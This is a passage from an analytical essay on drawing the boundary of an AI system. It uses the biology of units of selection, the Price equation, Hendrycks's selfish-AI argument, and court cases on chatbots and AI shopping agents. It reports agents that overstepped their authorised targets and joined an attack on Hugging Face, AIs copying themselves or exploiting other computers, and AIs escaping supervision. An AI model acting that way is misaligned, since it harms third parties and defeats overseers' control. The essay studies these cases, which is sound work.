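Experiments could distinguish these explanations better than records of past behaviour can. An experimenter would change one part at a time, as in the search for a privileged boundary, and check whether the system still pursues the goal.

| Change | If the model has the goal | If the scaffold supplies it | If it exists only in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the model with an equally able one | The goal disappears, unless the new model shares it | The goal persists | The goal persists if the new model can coordinate |
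| Replace the scaffold | The goal persists | The goal disappears | The goal persists if the agents can still communicate |
| Cut communication | Each agent still pursues the goal | Each agent still pursues the goal | The goal disappears |

The replacement model has to be as capable as the original because a weaker one might still have the goal but fail to reach it. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, failed to coordinate in Riedl's game but was still trying to match the number. The experimenter also has to block the usual route to the goal and see whether the system finds another. Otherwise a habit that survives the swap could be mistaken for a goal.

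Some results already cover parts of the table. Using what it learned from the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. If the two models ran in the same scaffold, this suggests that the tendency to overstep depends largely on the weights. But the figures are OpenAI's own, and they don't show how Astra would behave among hundreds of other agents that were already overstepping.

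Riedl changed the model and the prompt but never removed the shared feedback that links the agents in that game. As a baseline, he shuffled the recorded guesses so that the agents' moves no longer lined up in time. A more direct test would give each agent the feedback meant for a different group. Any remaining coordination would have to come from what the agents had in common before the game began.

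Even a clear result from cutting communication could mislead. METR found that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". An isolated agent has no peers to help, so removing the board would hide this inclination even though it belonged to the individual agents. To check, an experimenter could put one agent on a board where every other message comes from a script. If the agent still helped with the attack, there would be no need to credit the group with a goal of its own. METR couldn't try this with the main model involved because it had no way to query that model.

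## Whether natural selection offers a precedent for choosing the unit

Biologists have also long disagreed about where to draw boundaries. Suppose a gene for running faster helps a deer escape wolves, the deer has more fawns, and its herd grows. The gene, the deer and the herd have all done well, so biologists can ask which of them natural selection acts on and whose interests the speed serves. If biologists found a principled way to choose, a similar method might help us choose between the weights, the product and the organisation around it.

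### Genes, organisms and groups

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. The members of a population differ from one another (variation), the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential reproduction), and offspring tend to resemble their parents (heredity). These conditions aren't specific to genes or organisms, so genes in a cell, deer in a herd and herds in a valley could all meet them at the same time. A biologist can therefore use the conditions to determine whether a chosen population evolves by natural selection, but not to decide which population to choose.

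The biologist Richard Dawkins gave priority to genes because they last. A deer's particular combination of genes dies with it, but copies of a single gene can survive for millions of years. He called genes *replicators* and the organisms that carry them *vehicles*. The Encyclopedia of Life Sciences' *Selection* (2001) classes genes, chromosomes and genotypes as replicators, and cells, individuals, groups and species as vehicles.

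The philosopher David Hull pointed out in 1980 that Dawkins's replicators have two roles. *Units and Levels of Selection*, Lloyd's (2024) entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that they make copies of themselves and also influence whether those copies survive. Hull assigned the second role to *interactors*, which meet their environment as single units, with the result that some replicators spread more than others. A gene for speed in deer is a replicator, and the deer is an interactor, since wolves chase whole deer. Lloyd separates four questions: which things make copies, which interact with the environment, which benefit in the long run, and which end up with adaptations. People who disagree about whether the unit of selection is the gene or the deer may both be right, because they may be answering different questions.

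Some populations are also more Darwinian than others. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. It compares populations by how faithfully parents pass on their traits, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. A growing empire is a marginal case because it has no clear moment of reproduction. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they copy themselves without mutating.

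In his 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith also grades collectives such as bodies and herds by how they reproduce. He asks whether each new collective starts from a bottleneck, such as a single fertilised egg, whether some of its parts specialise in reproduction, and how much the parts depend on one another. A deer scores high on all three, a herd scores low, and a sponge falls in between. The bottleneck matters because cells descended from one egg are almost genetically identical, which leaves little variation for selection to act on inside the body.

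An evolutionary individual in this sense may still not be an agent. The philosopher Samir Okasha proposes that we can usefully treat an evolved thing as an agent only if it has *unity of purpose*, meaning its traits evolved to serve a single overall goal. Conflict inside the organism threatens this unity. For example, some mice carry a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype. A male with one copy typically passes it to about 90% of his offspring instead of the usual half, but males with two copies are sterile or die before birth, so the rest of the mouse's genes would do better without it.

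Okasha (2009), in *Units and levels of selection*, notes that selection can act at two levels at once while free-living units are merging into a larger whole. A half-merged group could therefore be a unit of selection before its parts are aligned enough for it to be called an agent.

### Dividing selection between levels

When selection acts at two levels, how much of it belongs to each? The population geneticist George Price gave biologists an equation for this in the 1970s. Suppose each individual has a trait $z$ and a fitness $w$, which is its number of offspring, and offspring always have their parent's trait. If all groups are the same size,

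$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(W_g, Z_g) + \mathrm{E}_g\big[\mathrm{Cov}_g(w, z)\big].$$

The left-hand side is average fitness times the change in the average trait over one generation. $Z_g$ and $W_g$ are the average trait and average fitness in group $g$. The first term on the right is selection between groups, which is positive if groups with more of the trait have more offspring. The second is selection within groups, which is positive if individuals with the trait usually have more offspring than others in the same group.

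Take eight animals in two groups, where 1 means that an animal has the trait:

| | Traits | Fitnesses | Average trait | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group one | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3, 3, 3, 4 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| Group two | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 0.25 | 1.75 |

Across all eight, the average trait is 0.5 and the average fitness is 2.5, so selection between groups is

$$\tfrac12(0.25 \times 0.75) + \tfrac12(-0.25 \times -0.75) = +0.1875.$$

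Within the groups, the covariances are

$$\tfrac{3+3+3}{4} - 0.75 \times 3.25 = -0.1875, \qquad \tfrac14 - 0.25 \times 1.75 = -0.1875,$$

and their average is −0.1875. The two terms cancel. Animals with the trait have 10 of the 20 offspring, so the trait stays at one half.

If the four animals with the trait are instead put in one group and the four without it in the other, both groups average 2.5 offspring, so selection between groups is zero. Neither group contains any variation in the trait, so selection within groups is zero too. The animals and their offspring are the same as before, but the two opposing forces have disappeared. Like the average reward in Jiang's reinforcement-learning example, total selection doesn't depend on where the boundaries are drawn, but its division into between-group and within-group selection does.

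Biologists usually answer that a group is real for this purpose only if its members affect one another's fitness. The numbers would arise, for example, if animals with the trait called out when they saw a predator, and each caller allowed every other animal in its group to raise one more offspring. An animal then has one offspring, plus one for each *other* caller in its group. In group one, each caller has $1+2=3$ and the silent animal has $1+3=4$. In group two, the caller has 1 and the silent animals have 2. Sorting the animals by trait ignores which of them can hear one another, and therefore which affect one another's fitness.

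Moving animals between groups could confirm which grouping is real. If someone swaps a caller from group one with a silent animal from group two, each group has two callers. Each caller now has two offspring and each silent animal has three, so the callers' share of the next generation falls from 50% to 40%. Sorting the same animals into different groups on paper doesn't change how many offspring they have.

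We can't detect these interactions from the equation alone. Suppose instead that animals with the trait always have three offspring and the others always have two, regardless of which animals they live with. In the original groups, selection between groups is still positive, at 0.0625, but only because group one contains more of the fitter animals, not because group life affects how many offspring they have.

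The criterion also allows different groups for different traits. An alarm call may reach the whole herd, whereas a doe's milk reaches only her own fawn. A group whose members affect one another's fitness counts as an evolutionary individual only if it also produces new groups that resemble it. In the example, the animals have offspring but the groups don't, so the groups are not evolutionary individuals.

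### What people copy, change and keep

An AI product contains several things that could play the part of genes:

| Candidate | What people copy | Where variation comes from | What decides whether it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole file, exactly | New training runs | Test results, cost and demand |
| Scaffold | Code, whole or in pieces | Programmers' edits | How well products built on it sell and perform |
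| Prompts | Text | Rewording by developers and users | Whether people think the wording works |
| Human–AI team | Routines and tools, but rarely the whole team | Changes of staff, software and habits | Whether the organisation keeps it |

In Hull's terms, the weights, code and prompts are replicators, and the product that customers try is an interactor. The parts affect one another's success, as the biologists' criterion requires. Some models do much better in one scaffold than in another, so whether the same weights succeed with customers could depend on the scaffold.

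The server-repair system shows why the distinction is useful. A customer who cares only about repaired servers has no reason to prefer version A or version B, because they act identically. Version B switches commands after a failure because of a line of code, which remains when engineers install a new model. In version A the same behavior depends on the model's weights, so a new model may lack it. The two versions are equally fit as interactors, but different replicators carry the successful trait.

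Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure when an AI deployment has become able to evolve. They would assess the surrounding agentic system as well as the model. Testing the weights alone could miss a scaffold that copies and edits its own prompts.

### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection among AIs will tend to make them selfish. He claims that Lewontin's conditions apply because AI systems already vary, developers retain and copy some of their features, and some systems do better than others. Competition favors traits that harm people. For example, a company that tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law has more options than a company that tells its AI never to break the law, and may outcompete it. Hendrycks argues that a few careful developers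 can't prevent this, because less altruistic AIs will displace theirs. He also expects AI generations to become very short, which would let selection act over many more generations in the same period.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses "selfish" for any trait that expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps people build more intelligent AIs counts as selfish if the new ones happen to be harder to understand, whether or not it wants influence. Hendrycks's argument could therefore be right about which systems spread even if none of them has a goal of spreading.

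His example also leaves open what the unit is. When a company replaces a strict rule with a weaker one and its rivals follow, the unit that spreads may be a sentence in a prompt. That sentence is a replicator but not an agent. The system that breaks the law is a model and scaffold acting on the sentence.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions. They mainly object that people with foresight do most of the selecting, so AI is a better example of domestication than of Darwinian evolution. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, an essay published by Human Progress, Boudry compares this with dog breeding. Breeders stop aggressive dogs from reproducing, so competition for human approval doesn't produce dogs that try to dominate their owners. Developers could likewise select for obedience, even in a ruthless market. Boudry and Friederich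 agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which highly capable AIs escape supervision and reproduce by themselves. They call this "going feral".

The comparison with dog breeding is convincing for traits that breeders can see. But breeders who wanted flat-faced dogs also got dogs that struggle to breathe, and developers can similarly select harmful traits along with useful ones. *Evolvable AI* (2026), by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. *Reply to Boudry* (2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, argues that even breeding can go wrong, because developers have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

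Müller and colleagues also cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or exploited weaknesses in other computers to do so. They say this ability is not yet a result of evolution but could allow a move to the ecosystem scenario. This reading seems right, because Lewontin's conditions require more than copying. The copies would also have to differ in ways that they passed on and that affected their survival.

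Deliberate choice doesn't remove selection, but it changes what we can infer from selection about a system's goals. A bacterium moves towards sugar because doing so helped earlier bacteria survive. A product may have a trait because a designer wanted it, because customers did, or because nobody noticed it during testing.

### Exact copies and interchangeable parts

Boudry and Friederich also ask where variation among AIs would come from. Cells with a nucleus make at most about one uncorrected error per ten billion DNA letters copied. Software can be copied practically perfectly, so chance errors will supply little variation, and most of it will have to come from training or redesign. Developers can also make large changes in a new system all at once, whereas organisms usually change in small steps. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which employs a researcher who co-wrote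 *Evolvable AI*, evolving AIs could also pass on traits they acquired during use.

Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of one model. Some copies may do better than others, but because their weights are identical, under the Price equation there is no selection on weights within the group. Selection can act only on differences between model versions. In this respect, the copies resemble the cells of a body that grew from one egg, and an evolutionary biologist might count them as a single individual.

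But the copies could still act as many agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for instance, ran mainly on one model but had separate memories. If those memories were copied into later agents, the memories could vary and undergo selection separately from the weights. The biological analogy would then need a second kind of replicator, carried by only some copies of the model.

Interchangeable parts create the opposite problem. Animal reproduction also shuffles genes, but a gene normally stays with the same other genes for the organism's whole life. An engineer can replace a product's model mid-task, and a rival firm can copy only its prompt. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens as improvements spread between lineages in this way. This is true if the unit is the whole product, because the product no longer has clear parents. But a successful part can still spread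 from product to product, much as a gene can pass between bacteria. Free recombination may therefore make the unit smaller without ending selection.

Unity of purpose is also harder to achieve when different firms select a system's parts. Suppose a supplier charges for every word its model produces and keeps the versions that earn the most, while the firm that writes the scaffold keeps whatever reduces the bill. The model and the scaffold will be selected for conflicting traits, even though customers buy them as one product. The t haplotype creates a similar conflict among a mouse's genes, except that the other genes can't replace it as the scaffold firm could replace its supplier.

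### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

The evolutionary biologists Rainey and Hochberg proposed in 2025 that humans and AI could together become a new unit of selection. Their main precedent is the eukaryotic cell, the kind that makes up animals and plants, which began when two independent microbes joined. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they see early signs of something similar in how AI influences whom people meet and which jobs they get, how people and AI systems shape each other, and how people increasingly depend on AI for memory and decisions. Humans could eventually supply reproduction and energy while AI served as the centre for information. The Institute describes the idea as speculative.

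Rainey and Hochberg's argument doesn't require the AI to reproduce. They imagine a system embedded across the whole world that changes in response to feedback. This makes it hard to meet Lewontin's conditions at the level of the human-AI combination. If everybody used the same AI, people could vary in how well they worked with it, but the AI would not vary. According to Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), a blog post about their paper, they also suggest that different AI systems could spread through different cultures. Competition between cultures could then become competition between combinations of culture and AI. That would supply some variation, but perhaps in a population of only a few members.

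Rainey later drew the line more strictly. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) says that today's language models broadly fit the description of a system that persists and improves without having offspring. Such a system can affect human evolution by changing which people do well. But if the human–AI combination does not reproduce, he places it largely outside full Darwinian individuality.

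Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, considers two routes that could take such a transition further. AI systems might reproduce independently and form partnerships with people, as two microbes once did, or parents might pass AI systems on to their children. Rainey explains that the interactions between a person and an AI that affect fitness must be inherited. Society could arrange this by giving each child a device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. The devices wouldn't need to enter human DNA, because a reliable social rule could ensure they were passed on.

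Companies now replace their models many times in one human generation, so a child could inherit her mother's account and stored memories but use completely different weights. Heredity would require that whatever made the mother's partnership with her AI successful survive the change of model. Memories and habits could more plausibly survive it than the exact behaviour of the weights.

Companies may be a more realistic example because they don't have to wait for people to have children. Rainey observes that businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and decision procedures in a portable AI system, it could copy the system to a new site and recruit new staff to work with it. A successful site might then produce others like it, and competition would select among combinations of business and AI. Staff would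 keep their jobs partly by complying with the AI's routines. This unit is close to the system whose boundary includes the model, scaffold and operators, except that the operators, unlike the routines, are replaceable.

Rainey warns that people might lose control of such a unit even though they created its other parts. In the eukaryotic cell, one of the microbes became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy but has lost most of its genes. Evolutionary theory does not guarantee that the biological partner will be in control.

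### Units of selection that aren't agents

A human–AI combination could evolve as a unit without having a mind or goals of its own. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) calls for a separate test of whether the combination forms one thinking system. On this view, information must pass in both directions between the person and the AI, last over time, guide several kinds of thought, and remain open to correction. A driver may depend completely on a navigation system without meeting this standard. Shi finds no established case of such integration between humans and AI, and notes that integration could also develop without producing a new unit of selection.

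Being a unit of selection is neither necessary nor sufficient for being an agent. The t haplotype, a group of linked genes in mice, spreads although it has no beliefs or plans. A mule looks for food and avoids danger, but it is almost always sterile, so it can't found a lineage on which selection could act. Those abilities evolved in its ancestors, and the mule can use them without being a unit of selection itself. Similarly, a custom-built AI system that nobody ever copied could still pursue a goal.

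Evolution can nevertheless help explain why some systems have goals. When the parts of a body can reproduce only if the whole body succeeds, selection tends to make them work together. This dependence is stronger evidence of a unified agent than interaction alone. Requiring it would exclude the mouse grouped with a thermostat in another country, because neither part affects the other's success, even though the pair scored higher for goal-directedness than the mouse alone. It would also exclude two mice fighting over cheese, which interact strongly but have conflicting interests.

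An AI product is harder to classify. Its model and scaffold affect each other's success, but either can continue without the other, whereas a deer's liver can't outlast the deer. A firm that loses confidence in the model can replace it and keep the scaffold, prompts and stored memories, while the same model continues to run in other firms' products.

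## How claims that a system is not an agent depend on the line drawn

Different firms can supply the parts of an AI product, so when the product causes harm, each firm can argue that another part or person caused it. Firms usually make this argument by moving the system boundary in one of three ways.

| Move | Typical claim | Where responsibility goes |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | "It is only a model that predicts text" | To whoever built or ran the software around the model |
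| Widening | "The user acted, and our software was the user's tool" | To the user |
| Detaching | "The software acted for itself" | To the software, which has no money |

Each of these claims tends to suit whoever makes it. Narrowing the boundary helps the firm that trained the weights. Widening it helps the firm that sells the product, and sometimes users who want to choose their own tools. Detaching helps the owner. Any of the claims could still be true, so a company's stated position should be assessed separately from other people's guesses about its motives.

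### The airline and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to a page linked in the same answer, customers could not apply after travelling, and Air Canada refused the refund.

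In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. According to the decision, the airline didn't explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, though the airline had not put it that way. He rejected the argument because the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

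Detaching the chatbot from its owner assumes both that the chatbot acted for itself and that its owner isn't responsible for what it does. Rivers rejected the first assumption, but the second is weaker. Employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, even though employees are undoubtedly agents. As stated, Air Canada's argument would also have excused it for anything its telephone staff told customers. An owner could therefore be liable even for a chatbot that passed every test for agency. Rivers also found that the airline itself had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that failure doesn't depend on whether the chatbot is an agent.

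### Whose visit an AI browser makes

The most detailed dispute about widening the boundary concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's computer and includes an Assistant that can log in to the user's Amazon account and place orders. As it works, the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on how to navigate the site.

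Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against accessing computers without authorisation. The two companies agreed on much of what happens during a visit but disagreed about who was visiting. Perplexity argued that "At bottom, the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). It compared the Assistant to a browser feature that fills in an address, according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*. Amazon replied that an address filler doesn't take instructions from its maker's servers, and that the Assistant's actions were therefore Perplexity's. In an earlier letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) had said that the "Comet AI agent" accessed its store, and accused Perplexity of deliberately preventing Amazon from identifying the agent.

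In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney barred Comet from Amazon's site. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* reports she found strong evidence that Perplexity accessed accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, was less sure how to describe the visit. At its hearing, one judge suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key to enter with. Another asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a news report on Stockopedia. On 4 August the court lifted the ban because it thought Amazon was unlikely to show that anyone but the user had accessed its computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, by McCarthy (2026), quotes the central passage, which calls the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

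This is narrower than a finding that the Assistant isn't an agent. The statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court read that word as covering people and organisations such as companies. The Assistant therefore couldn't count as the one who accessed the computer, and the judges had to choose between Perplexity and the user. They expressly said they weren't creating a legal regime for AI agents, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including claims for damages.

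Swapping parts, as in the server-repair system, wouldn't have settled the case, because the user's request and Perplexity's servers both affect what the Assistant does. If the user asks for a kettle instead of a toaster, the Assistant visits a different page. If the servers send random instructions, it probably finds neither. The request determines what the Assistant looks for and the servers determine how it gets there, so a legal rule has to determine which one counts as access.

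The route the data took mattered a great deal. PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* reports that Perplexity's servers never connect directly to Amazon's, and that Amazon's expert conceded that Perplexity sent no direct requests. A version of Comet that ran on Perplexity's servers might therefore lead to a different result, even if it bought the same kettle and the user noticed no change.

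In a comment below McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman draws a comparison with an older case about a television recording service. The company owned the machines, but a court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. Ticketmaster, however, won a case against a firm that supplied software for buying tickets in bulk. As Goldman understands the disputed facts, customers ran that software themselves, while the firm helped by relaying their requests through many internet addresses. He expects courts to look closely at how much a supplier does for its users, and warns that at some undefined point the supplier will become the legally relevant actor.

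The appeals court left the August ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint challenging the facts behind the ruling. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the court something contradicted by evidence from its own servers.

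At a district court hearing in November, the judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable, as Eslinger reported in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (2026). Under that claim, the employees would be the ones acting, which avoids the question of what the Assistant is. In the latest ruling, the judge cut parts of the lawsuit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 1 December 2026). The ruling does not mean that Amazon has proved those claims.

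### Stated reasons and suspected motives

Amazon says it sued because Comet puts customers' data at risk, makes shopping worse and conceals what it is. Perplexity called the lawsuit a "bald attempt" to keep out agents that "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon earns a great deal from advertising, but this doesn't show that it sued to protect that income, let alone that it is wrong about who visits its store.

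Perplexity has an interest too. It says it is defending people's right to choose their own AI, but if the visits count as its users' own, it also avoids liability for them under the hacking law. The law firm Cooley's summary, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), notes that the ruling may give AI developers some protection. There are also non-commercial reasons to favour Perplexity's reading. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union, which don't sell browsers, urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation, according to the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

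The benefit to users is less certain. The court worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary people criminally liable for using an agent. But Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the users, since the court held that the access was theirs. The court also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon used those terms in September against Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Constantin reports that customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed". So Amazon attributes an agent's visit to the agent's supplier when it relies on hacking law, but invokes the customer's agreement when it enforces its terms. These positions are compatible, just as a tenant who lends her key to a plumber banned from the building may break her lease and the plumber may also be trespassing.

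Meta's defence of Muse is a small example of narrowing, though it concerns privacy rather than agency. Amazon says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because it keeps them in secure storage that the agent can use without seeing them. Both statements could be true, because the part that reads web pages and chooses actions may never receive a password, while the product as a whole stores it and logs in with it. This separation could also help security, since a malicious web page can't get a model to reveal a password it never received. But a customer who wants to know what a thief could steal from Meta also needs to ask about the storage.

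Widening the boundary may also affect how carefully people supervise their tools. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous paper, describes a hypothetical investor whose trading agent has learned from three years of her transactions. Under competitive pressure, the agent starts exploiting less-informed traders, but its trades look so much like her own that she sees no reason to intervene. The paper predicts that users will find harm harder to notice when an assistant feels like part of them, and leaves this for future experiments to test.

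It also cites experiments by Köbis and others (2025). People were more willing to cheat through a machine when they could give it a broad goal or train it with examples, and machines were more likely than human delegates to follow fully unethical instructions. If both findings hold for shopping and trading agents, making the user solely responsible gives suppliers little reason to fix the part of the problem they control.

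### Separate duties for models and systems

European Union law assigns duties at more than one boundary. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes a *general-purpose AI model*, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products, from an *AI system*, which infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. According to the Act's preamble, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A language model's weights therefore count as a model, while a finished product that combines them with a scaffold is a system.

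| Role | Main duties under the Act |
|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document its training and testing, inform firms that build on it, follow a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | All of the above, plus test the model against attack, assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents |
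| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks to people, keep records, ensure accuracy and security, and design the system so that people can oversee it |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works |

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the second row if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Systems are high-risk mainly because of what people use them for, such as sorting job applications.

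None of these duties depends on whether anything is an agent. A developer who says "this is only a model" may be right, but that changes which duties apply without removing them all. A firm that sells a product built on its own general-purpose model can have duties in both roles. Firms can also change roles. For instance, an employer that adapts a general assistant to rank job applicants can take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider.

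This avoids having to pick one boundary, but it doesn't guarantee that somebody tests every combination. A model's developer can't try it in every scaffold. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the model's provider to tell firms that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, but those firms still have to test the finished product.

### Designs described as non-agentic

Some researchers would rather build AI that isn't an agent. In 2019, Eric Drexler proposed *Comprehensive AI Services*, in which many services would each perform a particular task, including developing new services, instead of one agent that can do everything. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed *Scientist AI*, which would have one part that forms theories to explain data and another that uses them to answer questions. It would also state how uncertain it was.

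The case for these designs is that many of the worst risks come from systems that pursue goals of their own. Such a system may deceive people or resist shutdown because honesty or shutdown would interfere with its goals. A system that only estimates what is true has no such goals, but could still help people find new medicines or check a risky plan. If this is right, we could get much of the benefit of advanced AI with much less danger.

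*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* classes both proposals as bounded services, in which people and institutions keep the authority to act. It identifies a weakness too: control can leak back to the AI if it persuades people, gives them badly calibrated advice or gets them to rely on it too much. Suppose that 2% of an adviser's recommendations are harmful, and the person who acts on them rejects a share $r$ of the harmful ones. The share of all recommendations that cause harm is then

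$$0.02\,(1-r).$$

With $r = 0.9$, the share is 0.2%. If the person approves everything, $r$ is zero and the share is 2%, the same as if the adviser had acted alone. The adviser is equally non-agentic in both cases, so we can't judge how safe the arrangement is from the adviser's design.

Software can also take the person's place. Suppose a predictor only estimates how likely each command is to repair the server in our running example. It initially gives restart and rollback 50% each. When restart fails, it gives restart 0% and rollback 100%. A scaffold that always runs the command with the highest estimate will then run rollback, just as version A does. Although the predictor only outputs estimates, the predictor and scaffold together score the same half bit of goal-directedness towards a working server as version A.

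They might adapt better than version A. If an update made repeating the failed command the right response, a predictor that kept learning from past repairs would learn this, and the scaffold would start repeating the command. The causal test could count this as a change of policy, depending on the variables chosen.

The claim that "Scientist AI is not an agent" describes the predictor. Whether the whole product is non-agentic also depends on what people connect to it. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the predictor as a guardrail that would estimate how likely an AI agent's proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk was too high. The combined system would then deliberately include an agent. This is not a reason to avoid building the predictor, and its lack of agency would still matter, because a guardrail with no goals would have no reason to help the agent get past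 it.

Drexler argues that a collection of services as a whole need not behave like a single agent maximising one utility function, even if some of the services are agents. He is right, but a particular collection still might, as the simulated countries of Jørgensen and colleagues did under some voting rules. Someone who claims that a set of AI services has no overall goal would have to test that set as people actually run it.

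### Good reasons for a narrow boundary

Someone may draw a narrow boundary for practical reasons, not to avoid responsibility. Testing ten models and twenty scaffolds separately takes 30 tests, while testing every combination takes 200. Separate tests also help to locate faults. If a model gives dangerous answers on its own, every product that uses it may have the same problem, and the model's developer can fix it once. Separate tests miss faults that appear only in combination, so they should reduce the number of combined tests without replacing them all.

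The division between model and scaffold also helps developers control the system. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out that messages between the two pass through an interface they can read. Developers can log the model's requests, restrict its tools, limit how fast it works and run its code in isolation without retraining it.

It also makes sense to place a duty on whoever can carry it out. Only someone with access to the weights can retrain them, but the scaffold's developer can add a permission check and an operator can stop a run. In Moffatt's case, the airline could correct its chatbot, but the passenger couldn't. An Air Canada employee had admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the company had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

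Several parties can be at fault at once. In the attack on Hugging Face, the test was faulty because it gave many agents impossible tasks. But blaming the set-up alone would be hard to defend, since at least one agent refused to join in. A contractor that had built the test might owe OpenAI money, but this wouldn't change how the models behaved once the test went wrong.

### A check for any such claim

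Before accepting that a system isn't an agent, or that somebody else acted, one can do three things:

1. Name the boundary that the claim is about.
2. Use that boundary for the benefits as well as the risks.
3. Repeat the test with the boundary one step wider.

Stating where the boundary lies often shows that two claims don't contradict each other, as with Meta's and Amazon's on passwords. It also makes vague reassurances easier to test. "The AI cannot delete files" would reassure a customer worried about losing files if it means that the scaffold has no command for deleting them, but not if it means just that the weights only produce text.

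The second step prevents people from combining the best figures from two systems. Suppose version B of the server-repair assistant handles 1,000 faults, and each command interrupts the service for a minute. The model chooses 1,000 commands, which repair 500 servers. The scaffold's retry rule then sends 500 more commands, which repair the rest.

| What the figures cover | Servers repaired | Minutes of interruption |
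|---|---|---|
| The model's commands | 500 | 1,000 |
| Model and scaffold | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| The scaffold's repairs but not its interruptions | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Each figure in the last row is correct for one boundary or the other, but together they don't describe a system that anyone could install. A company makes the same mistake if it advertises what its product can do with tools but cites safety tests of the model without them. Likewise, a critic who blames a model for interruptions that the retry rule caused should also credit the model with the repairs.

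The third step should widen the boundary one part at a time. If we keep adding parts, we eventually include a person, and then the system contains an agent whatever the software does. We should check whether the verdict changes and which added part changed it. In version B, the added part is one line of code that runs automatically in every installation, so the customer learns little about the product from a claim about the model alone.

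When the part added to the system is a person, we need to know whether they decide anything. An experimenter could replay old requests in a test copy and approve them all automatically. If an operator had rejected 30 of 1,000 requests, the replay would show what those 30 would have done. They might have been trivial, or they might have included the only request to delete the company's backups, in which case the operator mattered a lot despite approving 97% of what she saw. If she had rejected nothing, the replay would have the same outcome as the original run. She might still have stopped a more dangerous request if one had come, but her presence alone would be weak evidence of human control.
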